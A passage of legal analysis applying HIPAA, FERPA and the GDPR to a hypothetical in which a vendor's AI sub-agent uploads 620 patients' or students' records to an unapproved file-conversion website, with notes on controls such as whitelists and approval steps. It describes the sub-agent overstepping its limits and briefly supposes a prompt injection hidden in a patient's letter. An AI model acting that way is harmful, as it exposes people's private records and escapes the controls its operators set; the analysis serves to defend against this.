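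The law treats the hospital as knowing what its workforce and legal agents know. In the running example, the vendor learned of the upload on day 0 and told the hospital on day 50.

| | Vendor is the hospital's legal agent | Vendor is not its legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital legally discovers the breach | Day 0 | Day 50 |
| Last day to notify patients | Day 60 | Day 110 |
| Days left when the vendor reports on day 50 | 10 | 60 |
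| Last day to notify patients if the vendor had reported on day 60 | Day 60 | Day 120 |

All of these deadlines are outer limits. A vendor that waits 50 days to report an upload it already knows about has probably delayed unreasonably, since HHS lets it send a short first notice and supply the details later.

If the upload was legally the vendor's own act, a hospital facing the 60-day deadline could argue that the vendor's knowledge does not count, because the rule does not impute the knowledge of "the person committing the breach". That exclusion makes sense for an employee who steals records and tells nobody, but it is unlikely to cover a vendor whose staff noticed what its software had done. HHS's commentary treats a legal agent's discovery as the hospital's discovery, and many of the breaches that vendors discover are their own.

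Who else the hospital must notify, and when, depends on how many patients are affected and where they live. If a breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients, and HHS posts the incident on a public website. The hospital records smaller breaches in a log and submits it to HHS within 60 days of the end of the year. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the hospital must also notify prominent media outlets there. If a breach affects 620 patients, 400 in one state and 220 in another, the hospital must notify HHS promptly but doesn't have to notify the media.

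If the sub-agent had uploaded only the scans it could not open, and those scans had belonged to 90 people, the hospital could have reported the breach to HHS in the annual log. It would still have had to send all 90 patients a letter within the same 60 days.

These rules give hospitals an awkward incentive to supervise AI vendors less. A hospital that insists on approving each tool an AI agent calls may prevent a breach, but it also strengthens the case that the vendor is its legal agent. If a breach still happens, the hospital may owe a penalty for the vendor's mistake and have only ten days left to notify patients. A hospital that buys a closed service and doesn't ask how it works has 60 days to notify them and a good defence against a penalty for the vendor's mistake. FERPA, by contrast, requires a school to have direct control over a contractor before giving it records.

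Careful drafting can remove part of the problem. A contract can ban unapproved outside services and require the vendor to report incidents within, say, three days. Fixed terms like these bind the vendor without giving the hospital a right to issue interim instructions. They are less useful when the AI agent encounters a situation nobody foresaw, which is when a hospital would most want to intervene.

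### Whether software can "disclose" records

HHS must show that an impermissible disclosure occurred before it can penalise anyone for it. *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, made this harder. A thief had taken a laptop with unencrypted information on nearly 30,000 of the cancer center's patients, and employees had lost thumb drives with information on almost 6,000 more. According to Justia's case summary, *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. United States Department* (2021), HHS fined the center $4,348,000 but later conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. The court threw out the entire penalty on four independent grounds.

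One ground was the meaning of "disclosure". HIPAA's definition covers releasing, transferring, divulging or giving access to information, and the court read these verbs as describing "an affirmative act of disclosure, not a passive loss of information". WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021) adds that, on the court's reading, someone outside the organisation must also have received it. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that HHS would have to show that an outsider actually accessed the information.

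The upload seems to meet this test easily, because the sub-agent sent the files to another company, which processed them. The vendor might object that no person did anything affirmative, but it built and ran software that could send files to outside services, and the software did so. The vendor could also object that nobody at the conversion company read a file. Software sent the records and other software received them, so arguably the information never became known to anyone. The definition's words "provision of access" count against this objection, as does the fact that the company took in the files to work on their contents, but a vendor in Texas would certainly still raise it.

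Prompt injection is a harder case. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a patient's letter and the AI agent sends 620 records to the attacker. The court thought it "defies reason" to say that an organisation discloses information when someone steals it, and this is theft in any ordinary sense. But the vendor's own software sent the records. The closest human comparison is a clerk who emails files to a fraudster posing as a doctor. The clerk is deceived but still performs an affirmative act, which seems enough to distinguish the case from that of a stolen laptop.

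Francis (2021), in *The False Dilemmas of the Fifth Circuit's HIPAA Ruling*, criticises the court for separating acts from omissions so sharply. A thief took M.D. Anderson's laptop, but M.D. Anderson had let employees copy patient information onto unencrypted devices, which made the loss predictable. The criticism applies even more strongly to AI agents, because people choose an agent's tools, account and limits before it leaks anything, and a legal test limited to the final transfer could leave out the decisions that mattered most.

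The decision does not affect the duty to notify patients. A breach includes unpermitted acquisition and access as well as disclosure, so a theft can be a breach even if the hospital disclosed nothing.

### What HHS has collected

HHS has continued to describe passive losses as disclosures in settlements, which no court has to approve. In March 2026, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, a Maryland business associate whose software communicates with patients. An intruder had entered its systems in December 2020, and patient information later appeared on the dark web. HHS alleged that MMG had impermissibly disclosed the information of about 15 million people and had never told the health care providers it worked for about the breach.

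MMG paid $10,000, less than a tenth of a cent for each person affected, after HHS considered its finances. It also accepted three years of monitoring and agreed to give its clients, as far as possible, an accurate notice of the incident, which will arrive more than five years after the intrusion. If MMG was a client's legal agent, that client's own 60 days to give notice began when MMG discovered the intrusion, or should have, and ran out before the client knew about it.

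Other business associates have paid more. HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of its settlements and penalties, includes a $350,000 payment by MedEvolve in 2023 over patient information on an unsecured server. Payments for missing contracts have ranged from $31,000 in 2017 to $1.55 million in 2016. In 2018 a Florida physicians' group settled after sharing patient information with an "unknown vendor" without a contract, which is similar to what the sub-agent did. The first settlement for late notice alone, in January 2017, cost $475,000.

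If HHS imposes a penalty instead of settling, it generally counts one violation for each person affected, so the upload would count as 620 violations. It may separately count a violation for each day that safeguards were lacking. The 2013 schedule set penalties of $100 to $50,000 per violation, with a limit of $1.5 million a year for violations of the same provision, however many there were. HHS has since adjusted the amounts for inflation and applied lower yearly limits to less blameworthy violations.

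### What the hospital and the vendor have to prove

After an impermissible use or disclosure, the hospital or the vendor has the burden of proving either that it sent every required notice or that the incident was not a breach. It therefore needs to know which files the sub-agent uploaded, when and to whom, and what the recipient did with them. If it cannot tell which patients' files were uploaded, it may have to notify everyone whose records it reasonably believes were included.

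The Security Rule requires some of the necessary records. Hospitals and business associates must give each user a unique name or number for tracking, have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information, and regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The rule defines a user as a person or entity, so it does not clearly require a separate identity for an AI agent. But if the agent works through the clerk's login, the log will show the clerk opening 620 files, and the hospital will struggle to prove who or what opened them.

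The rule also does not specify how much detail a log must contain. A hospital's record system may list every file that the AI agent opened but not the upload, which happened on the vendor's computers. Reconstructing the incident requires the clerk's prompt, the AI agent's instructions to the sub-agent, and each call to an outside service. The hospital should secure access to these records in the contract, because the Security Rule does not mention prompts or sub-agents.

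Someone also has to review the logs. HHS said a $5.5 million settlement it announced in 2017 showed the importance of audit controls. Neglecting a log can also make the notification deadlines earlier. Suppose the upload happened 20 days before day 0, and the vendor's log flagged an unknown web address that day. If a reasonably diligent vendor would have followed up at once, the law treats the breach as discovered on day −20. The vendor then had until day 40 to tell the hospital, so its report on day 50 was late. If the vendor was the hospital's legal agent, the hospital's deadline for notifying the patients also fell on day 40, ten days before the hospital heard about the upload.

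## FERPA's school official and the direct control requirement

Unlike a hospital, a school district must control its contractor. FERPA lets a contractor see student records without consent only if the contractor is under the district's "direct control". The U.S. Department of Education has generally let schools meet this requirement with a contract, though the words suggest something stricter. Courts have had few chances to disagree because families cannot sue to enforce FERPA.

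The 620 people in the running example are former students, but FERPA still protects their files. The U.S. Department of Education's FERPA regulations, *34 CFR Part 99*, define a student as anyone who is or has been in attendance. They exclude records that a school creates or receives after a student leaves, but only if those records do not concern the person's time as a student.

### Who can be a school official

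FERPA's regulations define a "party" as an individual, agency, institution or organization, and a disclosure as giving a party access to identifiable information from a student's records. An AI agent is not a party, so it cannot be a school official. As under HIPAA, a district that runs everything on its own servers discloses nothing to an outsider. In the running example, the vendor runs the agent, so the vendor has to qualify as a school official.

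The vendor must do work for which the district would otherwise use employees. When the Department added outside parties to the rule in 2008, it explained in the Federal Register that this condition keeps the exception from covering every company that wants student records in order to sell something. A school cannot give students' ID numbers to an insurer that wants to offer them cheaper car insurance, but it can give records to an outside lawyer even if it has never employed one and nobody on its staff could do the work. Archiving is ordinary clerical work, so the vendor easily meets this condition.

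The Department justified the exception by saying that these outsiders are "acting for" the school rather than selling it products and services. A company that supplies AI agents arguably does both. How the company handles the records is a better test than how it charges for its software, and here the vendor does the archiving itself, on its own computers.

The vendor must also be under the district's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records. It must be subject to FERPA's limits on use and redisclosure, under which it may use the records only for the purpose for which the district shared them and may not pass them on without consent unless FERPA allows it.

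In its annual notice of FERPA rights, the district must give families its general criteria for who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest. Under the U.S. Department of Education's guidance for schools and districts, *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014), a provider must meet those criteria. If the notice mentions only employees and volunteers, no contract can make the vendor a school official.

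Unlike HIPAA, this exception does not require a written contract. According to the guidance, a website's terms of service may be enough if they contain the necessary limits and the school or district agreed to them before using the service. A clerk who signs up for an AI agent online therefore does not automatically put the district in breach. But many clerks have no authority to accept terms for a district, and the terms of a general AI service may let the company use whatever its customers upload.

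### Which records the AI agent may open

School officials may see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), the Department finds such an interest when an official needs to review a record to do their job. The vendor's job covers only the 620 leavers.

The district must use "reasonable methods" to limit officials to the records they need. These can be physical, technological or administrative, such as a locked cabinet, a restricted account or a written policy. A district that relies on a policy alone must ensure the policy is effective.

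In 2008 a parent told the Department that her district's software let every school official read every special education student's individual education plan. The Department replied in the Federal Register that FERPA already prohibited access without a legitimate educational interest, and that her example showed why schools need adequate controls. It did not accept broad software permissions as an excuse. An AI agent working through a clerk's account presents the same problem on a larger scale.

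A policy for an AI agent is easy to mistake for a technological control because it can be written into the software. Suppose the vendor adds a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to open only the files of last year's leavers. That line works much like a memo to staff. The model will usually follow it, but if it doesn't, nothing prevents the agent from opening the other files. An account that contains only the 620 files does prevent this. A district that relies on the written instruction should test whether it works and check afterwards which files the agent opened.

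### What the Department has accepted as direct control

During the 2008 rulemaking, some commenters asked whether direct control required a school to monitor a contractor's operations, and how it applied to subcontractors and database hosts. The Department answered in the Federal Register that a school should not disclose records to a provider "unless it can control that party's maintenance, use, and redisclosure" of them. For example, a school could require a contractor to keep the records in a particular way and make them available to parents on request. It did not say that schools had to monitor anyone.

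The Department of Education revised the FERPA regulation so that "direct control" covers only the use and maintenance of the records. A contractor can therefore be under a school's direct control and still be an independent contractor under employment law. HIPAA, however, uses the same phrase to describe an organisation's own workforce.

One commenter suggested a standard from financial privacy law instead, under which a school would have to choose contractors capable of protecting the records and require them by contract to do so. The Department considered this unworkable because schools would need formal contracts with everyone who helps them, including parent volunteers. It still recommended written agreements as one way to make a contractor's duties clear. It accepted that schools could find it harder to control web-based and email services, and said that they should use their contracts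 to forbid any use of or access to the records that the school had not authorised.

In 2014 the U.S. Department of Education told schools that they would "usually be able to establish direct control through a contract". That guidance covers services that students or parents log into and expressly excludes systems that only staff use, such as the one in the archive job. The same regulation governs both, however, and nothing in it suggests that staff systems need a different kind of control. The Congressional Research Service adds that a school can use a memorandum of understanding to establish direct control over police officers who provide its security.

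Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, objects that a school can make a commercial AI platform a school official through a contract clause, after which the platform handles student data with little further oversight. This fairly describes the Department's position. Whether the regulation requires more when an AI agent does the work depends on the meaning of "direct control", which has at least three plausible readings.

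### Control by contract

If a contract is enough, the vendor qualifies once it agrees to use the files only for archiving and not to share them. The Department supports this reading, which also makes some practical sense. Many districts have no one on staff who can judge the design of an AI agent, but they can negotiate terms and sue a vendor that breaks them. The regulation also requires control over records, not over every detail of the work. For example, a district can restrict what its lawyer does with student files without telling her how to argue a case.

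The main difficulty is the regulation's wording. A separate condition already subjects the contractor to FERPA's limits on use and redisclosure. If repeating those limits in a contract also counts as direct control, the direct control condition adds very little.

A contractual promise is also a weaker form of control when software does the work, because the vendor can break it without knowing. Suppose the contract bans unapproved outside services and the vendor intends to comply, but the sub-agent uploads the files to one anyway. The district had the right to forbid the upload, but it had no way to stop it and doesn't learn of it until day 50.

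### Control by settings

A stricter reading would require the district to decide, through settings in the software, which files the AI agent can open, which tools it can call and where it can send data. This fits the Department's 2008 explanation well, since the test was whether the school "can control" what happens to the records. Settings also work as quickly as the AI agent acts. If the district had blocked every website except those of a few approved suppliers, the upload would have failed.

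However, the regulation does not mention settings in the control condition, and elsewhere it expressly allows schools to limit access through policies alone. It is therefore hard to argue that "direct control" implicitly requires technology. Also, when a vendor hosts the product, it usually holds the master settings and can change them in an update, so the district's control over the settings would itself depend on the contract.

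Settings are also better at limiting where records go than what an AI agent does with them. An agent with permission to write to the archive could still save one student's disciplinary file under another student's name.

### Control by approval of each step

Under the most literal reading of "direct control," a district employee would have to approve everything the AI agent does with the records, which is roughly how a school controls a parent volunteer in the front office. The employee may also notice a danger that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract or choosing the settings. If the clerk had been asked whether to send 620 students' files to an unknown website, she would probably have said no.

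Approving every step would take too long. If each file needed five steps and each approval took ten seconds, the clerk would need more than eight and a half hours to get through 620 files. She would stop reading the messages well before the end, and the district's control would be only nominal. The Department does not expect this kind of supervision over people, either. It accepts outside lawyers as school officials even though schools do not approve each page their lawyers read.

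Under current law, a district with a careful contract has probably met the direct control requirement. For AI agents, though, the Department's own explanation is a good argument for also using settings that restrict where the software sends records, because without such restrictions the district has no practical control over redisclosure. A person's approval is most useful for the rare step that would send records to a new recipient. In the running example, the clerk could have given or refused it with one click.

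### What federal officials have said about AI

The U.S. Department of Education does not appear to have issued guidance on how direct control applies to AI agents. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote only that AI tools in schools "may raise novel issues" for student privacy. A Department letter to colleges, *SPPO DCL to IHEs Regarding NSLVE* (February 2026), concerned a national study of students' political engagement.

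In a memo to the Department, *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, Langevine (2026) asked for binding guidance and conditions on federal funding. Universities would have to follow standard rules limiting the collection, use and sharing of student data for AI beyond core educational functions.

The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the existing rules already apply. *Statement of Cody Venzke* (Venzke, 2025), its testimony to a House subcommittee, said that student data in educational AI must remain under the direct control of schools, "not technology providers". This is surely right, but it leaves open whether a signed contract is enough to give a district that control.

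### How records may pass to another company

The archive job also sends the records to the model provider. HIPAA allows this under the right kind of contract, but FERPA by default prohibits a party that receives student records from disclosing them to any other party without consent. Section 99.33 may permit the disclosure in two ways.

The section allows the "officers, employees, and agents" of the receiving party to use the information for the original purpose. The vendor might argue that the model provider is its agent in the legal sense. That term could fit a small firm that takes the vendor's instructions, but it is a poor fit for a large company that offers every customer the same service on the same terms.

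The other, more promising route lets a district share records on the understanding that the vendor will make further disclosures on the district's behalf. Each further disclosure has to fit one of FERPA's exceptions, so the model provider would normally have to qualify as a school official too. It would need to be under the direct control of a district with which it has no contract. That is possible only if control can pass down a chain of agreements, from district to vendor to model provider. The Department's acceptance of contracts makes this plausible, though its 2008 answer to the question about subcontractors gave only the general test.

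Under the recordkeeping rule in section 99.32, when the district allows further disclosures, it must also record the names of the additional parties and the legitimate interest each has in the information. Unlike HIPAA, FERPA therefore seems to require the district to record the model provider's name.

The general duty to record disclosures, however, does not apply to disclosures to school officials. One commenter had asked for an audit trail, but the Department thought that recording these disclosures would be too burdensome. The rule on additional parties specifies what the district must include in "the record of the disclosure required under this section". If the vendor is a school official, the district does not have to record the disclosure to the vendor, and arguably has no record in which to name the model provider.

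On the other hand, section 99.33 makes compliance with the naming rule a condition of any further disclosure on the district's behalf. It would be strange if that condition did not apply to outsourcing, where further disclosures are common. The wording supports either view, and a list of the vendor's subcontractors takes a district very little effort to obtain.

No such list could have included the file-conversion company, because the sub-agent found it during the job. The upload was an improper redisclosure in any case. The company may have done work that a district employee could have done, but the district had no control over it through a contract, settings or supervision, and nothing bound the company to FERPA's limits on use. FERPA also requires schools to use reasonable methods to identify the parties to whom they disclose records, and nobody knew who ran the website.

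Because the conversion company was not a school official, the recordkeeping exemption does not cover the upload. The district should record the upload in the records of all 620 students and name the company as the recipient. Each entry must also state the company's legitimate interest in the files, but the company had none.

### Who answers to whom after the upload

The vendor tells the district about the upload on day 50. Under HIPAA, the hospital might have only ten days left to write to the patients. FERPA sets no deadline because it does not require a letter. In 2008 a commenter asked the Department to make schools notify families of unauthorised releases, and the Department answered in the Federal Register that it had no authority to do so. FERPA requires only the entry in the student's record, which a parent or student will see if they ask to inspect the file. Few people ask to inspect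 old school files, so most of the 620 might never find out.

Those who do find out can complain to the Department, generally within 180 days of the violation or of when they knew or should have known about it. They cannot sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that FERPA's rules against disclosure create no personal rights enforceable under section 1983, the federal statute for suing state and local officials who violate federal rights. The Court pointed out that FERPA is written as a condition on federal funding, which the government may not give to a school that has a "policy or practice" of disclosing records improperly.

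The phrase "policy or practice" also limits what the Department can do. The Department can investigate a single incident, find a violation and tell the district what to change. It must then give the district a reasonable time to comply voluntarily. If the district does not comply, the Department can seek an order against it, but it can withhold or terminate funding over improper disclosures only if it finds that the district had a policy or practice of making them.

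One upload that the district did not know about is probably neither a policy nor a practice. But the way a district configures software could well be a practice, since the same settings apply to every job. If the district learned of the upload on day 50 and still let the AI agent use any website, the next upload would be much harder to describe as an isolated mistake.

In any event, the district faces little financial risk. The Department relies on voluntary compliance and, according to Clarke, has never imposed a financial penalty for a FERPA violation.

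FERPA has one sanction aimed at outsiders. If the Department finds that a third party improperly redisclosed student records, the district that supplied them may not give that party access to its student records for at least five years. The regulation uses the term "outside party" for a contractor acting as a school official, which weakens any objection by the vendor that it is not a third party. The vendor could also promise to fix the problem, since the Department must give third parties time to comply. It is unclear how much this would help, because the text ties the ban to the finding of improper redisclosure and does not mention what the vendor did afterwards.

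The ban applies only to records from the district concerned, so a vendor with hundreds of customers could survive it, but the district would have to replace a system it may use every day. The conversion company would not be banned unless it passed the files to someone else.

### How a state law can reach the vendor

FERPA does not override stronger state privacy laws, and Clarke reports that more than 13 states had student data laws supplementing it by early 2025. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act applies directly to education technology companies. It bars them from selling students' personal information or using it for targeted advertising, and it requires them to maintain reasonable security procedures.

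In the running example, the security duty matters most. The vendor did not sell the files or use them for advertising, but it let a sub-agent send entire student records to any website that offered to convert them. That would be hard to call reasonable security, so the vendor would have broken its own duty under California law, whatever its contract with the district said.

The statute covers services designed and marketed for schools, so the supplier of a general office AI agent might fall outside it. Other state laws determine whether the 620 former students get a letter, and those laws differ in the kinds of data they cover.

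### The PowerSchool breach

In December 2024 an attacker stole data from PowerSchool, a company whose software many American schools use to manage student records. PowerSchool disclosed the breach publicly on January 7, 2025. According to the National Law Review, the stolen data included Social Security numbers, medical information, disability records and custody information.

Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that the breach affected nearly 50 million students and teachers and 4,700 school districts, while the National Law Review reports 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

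The incident involved records passing through several companies, though not an AI agent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that PowerSchool's owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, directed it to move cybersecurity work to contractors abroad. They say this arrangement required data-management tools that let the contractors bypass consent protocols and reach protected school district computers. If they are right, the software gave contractors a way around the control that districts had by contract.

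FERPA is poorly suited to a case like this. It penalises schools that have a policy or practice of releasing records or permitting access to them, and a theft from a supplier does not fit that description well. The Department acknowledged in 2008 that FERPA does not dictate how schools must safeguard records. The families and districts therefore relied largely on ordinary claims such as negligence and breach of contract. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says that people filed more than fifty class actions before a judicial panel brought them together in a federal court in San Diego.

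On March 18, 2026, the court allowed much of the case to continue, including claims against PowerSchool for negligence, negligent training and supervision, and breach of fiduciary duty. School districts can also pursue PowerSchool for breach of contract, according to *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by KTMC, another of the plaintiffs' firms. A week later, the judge let negligence claims proceed against Movate, which the plaintiffs say contributed to the breach.

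The ruling on Bain is the most interesting for AI agents because it depends on control. Hausfeld's *Court denies motions to dismiss in PowerSchool Data Breach Litigation*, also by plaintiffs' lawyers, says the claims against Bain may continue because the plaintiffs allege that it exercised operational control. Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of California* (2026) similarly warns investment firms to be careful about directing the daily operations of companies they own. A court that applied the same reasoning to an AI agent would ask who decided what tools it had and how it could reach the records. That might be a company that never signed a contract with the district.

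These rulings decide only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could support their claims. Hagens Berman's *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the case as active.

Districts are plaintiffs in this litigation, but they can be defendants when the complaint concerns their own decision to share data. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois let a student and a parent pursue most of their claims against PowerSchool and the Chicago Board of Education over a college-preparation platform. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025), they allege that the company and the board illegally collected and disclosed students' information. Their claims rest on contract law and on federal and California laws against intercepting communications. The judge dismissed the section 1983 claims against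 PowerSchool.

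## GDPR processors and sub-processors

FERPA leaves most of a supplier's duties to contracts and state law. The GDPR imposes duties on the supplier directly, and data protection authorities can fine a supplier that breaks them. It also requires the institution to authorise each further company before that company handles personal data. HIPAA has no such requirement. An AI agent that sends personal data to a new service it finds mid-task is therefore likely to break the GDPR, even if the service is safe.

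### Who is a controller and who is a processor

Under the GDPR, a controller "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, while a processor acts on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, publishes the main guidance on both terms. Its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) base the roles on what each party actually does. A company that decides why and how to use the data is therefore a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

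The GDPR's definitions of controller and processor cover people, companies, public authorities and other bodies, so an AI agent can be neither. A processor must also be a separate organisation from the controller. Employees and temporary staff aren't processors, because they work under the controller's direct authority and the EDPB describes a processor as working outside it. HIPAA distinguishes workforce from business associates in much the same way.

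The controller must decide the purpose and what the EDPB calls the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and what kinds of recipients may have access. A processor may decide practical matters, such as which software to use and the details of security. For example, an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much and by when, and the payroll company chooses its own software.

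The vendor may choose its own software, but it needs the hospital's agreement before it gives another company access to the data. An AI agent's choice of tools can fall under both rules. When a payroll company installs a new program on its own computers, the program's maker normally sees none of the data. When an AI agent calls an online file converter, it chooses both the software and a company that will receive the data. The vendor should need the hospital's agreement in that case, because who receives the files matters far more to patients than which program converts them.

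An institution that buys a standard product remains the controller. In the EDPB's example, a municipality uses a worldwide cloud service for its schools. As controller, the municipality must make sure that the provider follows its instructions on storage and deletion, whatever the standard service offers. The provider must describe the service in detail, and the controller must actively approve how the processing will work. The vendor of an AI agent can list the data, tools and recipients involved, even though it cannot list in advance every step the agent will take.

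In the running example, the hospital or school is the controller, the vendor is its processor, and the model provider is a further processor, usually called a sub-processor. These roles can change with the activity. If the model provider used the 620 files to train a model for its other customers, it would break the GDPR by doing so and would be a controller for that training.

### What Articles 28 and 29 require

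Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of proper safeguards. The EDPB treats this as a continuing duty, so the hospital should recheck the vendor at suitable intervals, with audits where appropriate. HIPAA does not require this monitoring.

The controller and processor need a written contract that sets out the purpose and duration of the processing, the operations involved, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The EDPB wants these described in detail and objects to contracts that only repeat the GDPR. A clause that lets the vendor do whatever its services require, as HHS's sample wording does, would describe an AI agent's work poorly.

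The contract must also limit the vendor to the controller's documented instructions. Article 29 places a similar limit directly on the vendor and on anyone with access to the data who works under either organisation's authority, such as the records clerk. Both articles make an exception for processing that EU or national law requires.

A typed prompt can probably count as a documented instruction. The EDPB accepts any written form as long as the parties can keep a record of it, and it recommends storing instructions with the contract. A message from the vendor's AI agent to its sub-agent is part of how the vendor carries out the hospital's instruction, not an instruction from the hospital.

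The EDPB also lets a processor suggest steps that become instructions once the controller accepts them. An AI agent could therefore show the clerk its plan, which could become instructions when she approved it. The hospital would have to decide beforehand which plans a clerk may approve. Otherwise, a clerk in a hurry could authorize the vendor to do something the hospital's lawyers had refused.

A processor must also immediately tell the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. This duty is based on the assumption that a person at the vendor reads the customer's instructions. If a clerk asks an AI agent to archive files that the hospital should have deleted years ago, the agent may finish before anyone at the vendor has considered whether the request is lawful. The vendor could program the agent to flag obvious problems, but it is unclear how good those checks would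 have to be.

The vendor needs the controller's prior written authorisation before it engages a sub-processor. The authorisation can be specific, naming one company for one activity, or general. Under a general authorisation, the vendor must tell the controller about each new sub-processor early enough for the controller to object. If the controller does not answer in time, a request for specific authorisation fails, but a change under a general authorisation can go ahead.

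The EDPB expects the vendor to point out each planned change of sub-processor, so a web page listing the current ones is not enough. The vendor should also say where the new sub-processor is, what it will do and what safeguards it has. The vendor must then bind the sub-processor in writing to the vendor's own data protection duties, including allowing the controller's audits, though the wording can differ.

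The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) answers questions from the Danish authority about how far down the processing chain a controller's duties extend. Under the opinion, the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* adds that the controller should have a description of the processing that shows who is responsible for what.

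The vendor should propose suitable sub-processors, but the controller makes the final decision on each one and remains responsible for checking its guarantees. The EDPB allows the controller to build on information from its processor and does not require it to routinely read every contract in the chain. The controller should check more thoroughly when the processing presents a high risk, as processing a hospital's archive of whole medical histories probably does.

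If a sub-processor fails in its data protection duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. A hospital can therefore claim against the vendor it chose, without pursuing a model provider or cloud host it has no contract with.

### The Spanish guidance on AI agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guide applies these roles to AI agents in more detail than the EDPB does. Under the guide, the controller that chose to use an AI agent is responsible for the agent's processing. If the agent runs entirely on the controller's own systems, the controller doesn't need to analyze any other company's role. Otherwise, it has to assess the role of each outside service separately, based on what the agent sends or receives.

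| What happens | Role of the outside organisation |
|---|---|
| The AI agent looks up opening hours, and the service cannot link the query to a user | None |
| The AI agent sends text containing no personal information, but the service links it to a user to keep the context of the work | Processor |
| The AI agent sends personal data for storage, translation or similar work | Processor |
| The AI agent obtains personal data from a public authority's records | Separate controller |
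| A health facility's AI agent sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer | Separate controller |
| Another company supplies the whole AI agent as a service and handles personal data through it | Processor |

Under this scheme, the file-conversion company would be a processor for the conversion, although nobody authorised it. If its terms let it keep the files to improve its own product, it would be a controller for that further use. The hospital might not know which terms apply. The AEPD warns that an AI agent could give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, perhaps in exchange for access to a service, and advises controllers not to let agents give consent automatically without some check.

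The controller must also map the data flows, recording for each system which third parties receive data and in what role. If an AI agent adds recipients, the controller may have to update its formal record of processing and tell the people whose data is involved. The controller needs to review the map regularly, because internet services often change their terms, or even how they work, without notice. A hospital that checked a translation service in January might find by June that the service has started reusing customers' text.

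Memory creates a less visible flow of personal data. A language model does not retain past jobs by itself, so developers add storage that lets an AI agent use earlier work. The AEPD distinguishes this working memory from the logs of what the system did. Either can hold personal data long after a job ends. If one AI agent serves several departments and keeps everything in a single store, details from the archive job could appear in a billing query.

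The AEPD therefore suggests separating memory by activity, case and user, with fixed deletion dates. Switching off storage for a risky task is safer than telling the AI agent to ignore stored data, which would still be there. Logs are harder to handle because a hospital needs them to reconstruct a leak, but a model provider's logs may combine prompts from every department. The guide recommends that such shared components record little more than a request's origin and type, while the controller keeps a separate full record for each activity.

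Of the controls the guide recommends, a catalogue of approved services matters most for the running example. The controller can use it as a whitelist and narrow it for each activity, so that an archiving job can reach only archiving tools. The guide also recommends checking what an AI agent sends to a tool, requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions such as sending communications, and requiring an express action by the user for bulk transfers. Automatic circuit breakers could stop a job when the agent opens or tries to send unusually large amounts of data. A whitelist would have stopped the upload of the 620 files, and an approval step would at least have let the clerk review it first.

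The AEPD also borrows the Rule of 2, a minimum standard from computer security. Without supervision, an AI agent should have at most two of three capabilities: reading material that outsiders may have tampered with, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically. The archive job combined all three, because patients' letters are outside material, medical files are sensitive, and the sub-agent could send files without asking anyone. The hospital would have had to remove one capability, and the power to send was the easiest to remove.

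The guide acknowledges that human approval has limits. A supervisor needs the authority, training, information and time to overrule the software. The AEPD says that neither the user nor the supervisor can take over the controller's duty of care, although organisations may be tempted to blame the supervisor when a badly designed system fails. If approving the upload had been one of two hundred clicks the clerk made that morning, the hospital would still have to explain why it had designed the job that way.

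### How the UK regulator's report compares

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. In its January 2026 report, the ICO holds organisations responsible for their AI agents, as Spain's AEPD does in its guide. The ICO offers early thoughts and four scenarios for the next two to five years, and the law blog Inside Privacy says the report is expressly not intended as guidance. The AEPD calls its guide an introductory study, but it assigns roles to typical services and lists controls. The guide is therefore more useful to a vendor that wants to know whether its translation tool is a processor.

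The ICO warns that organisations may define an AI agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "records administration" would cover the archive job and almost anything else a hospital does with a file, so it would be hard to show that an unexpected step fell outside it. The ICO also found that a system's design affects how data protection law applies to it. Its examples of poor design include connecting an agent to databases it does not need and having no way to stop the agent's activity or control further sharing.

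### When the AI agent picks a service nobody authorised

Suppose the hospital has given the vendor general authorisation to use sub-processors. Their contract lists the model provider and three others, and gives the hospital 30 days to object to any addition. The sub-agent found the conversion service and used it within seconds. The upload broke Article 28 both because the hospital had no chance to object and because the vendor had no written contract with the company that runs the service.

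The vendor might reply that 30 days suits purchasing departments and that the parties could agree on something faster. Article 28 sets no minimum period. The vendor's software could send the hospital a new company's details, and the hospital's software could compare them with criteria written by the hospital's lawyers and object within a second. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the EDPB lets the parties agree how and in what format to supply information about sub-processors. The AEPD suggests using AI agents to check outside services' changing terms automatically. If the hospital wrote the criteria and can change them, it makes some sense to treat the result as the hospital's own decision.

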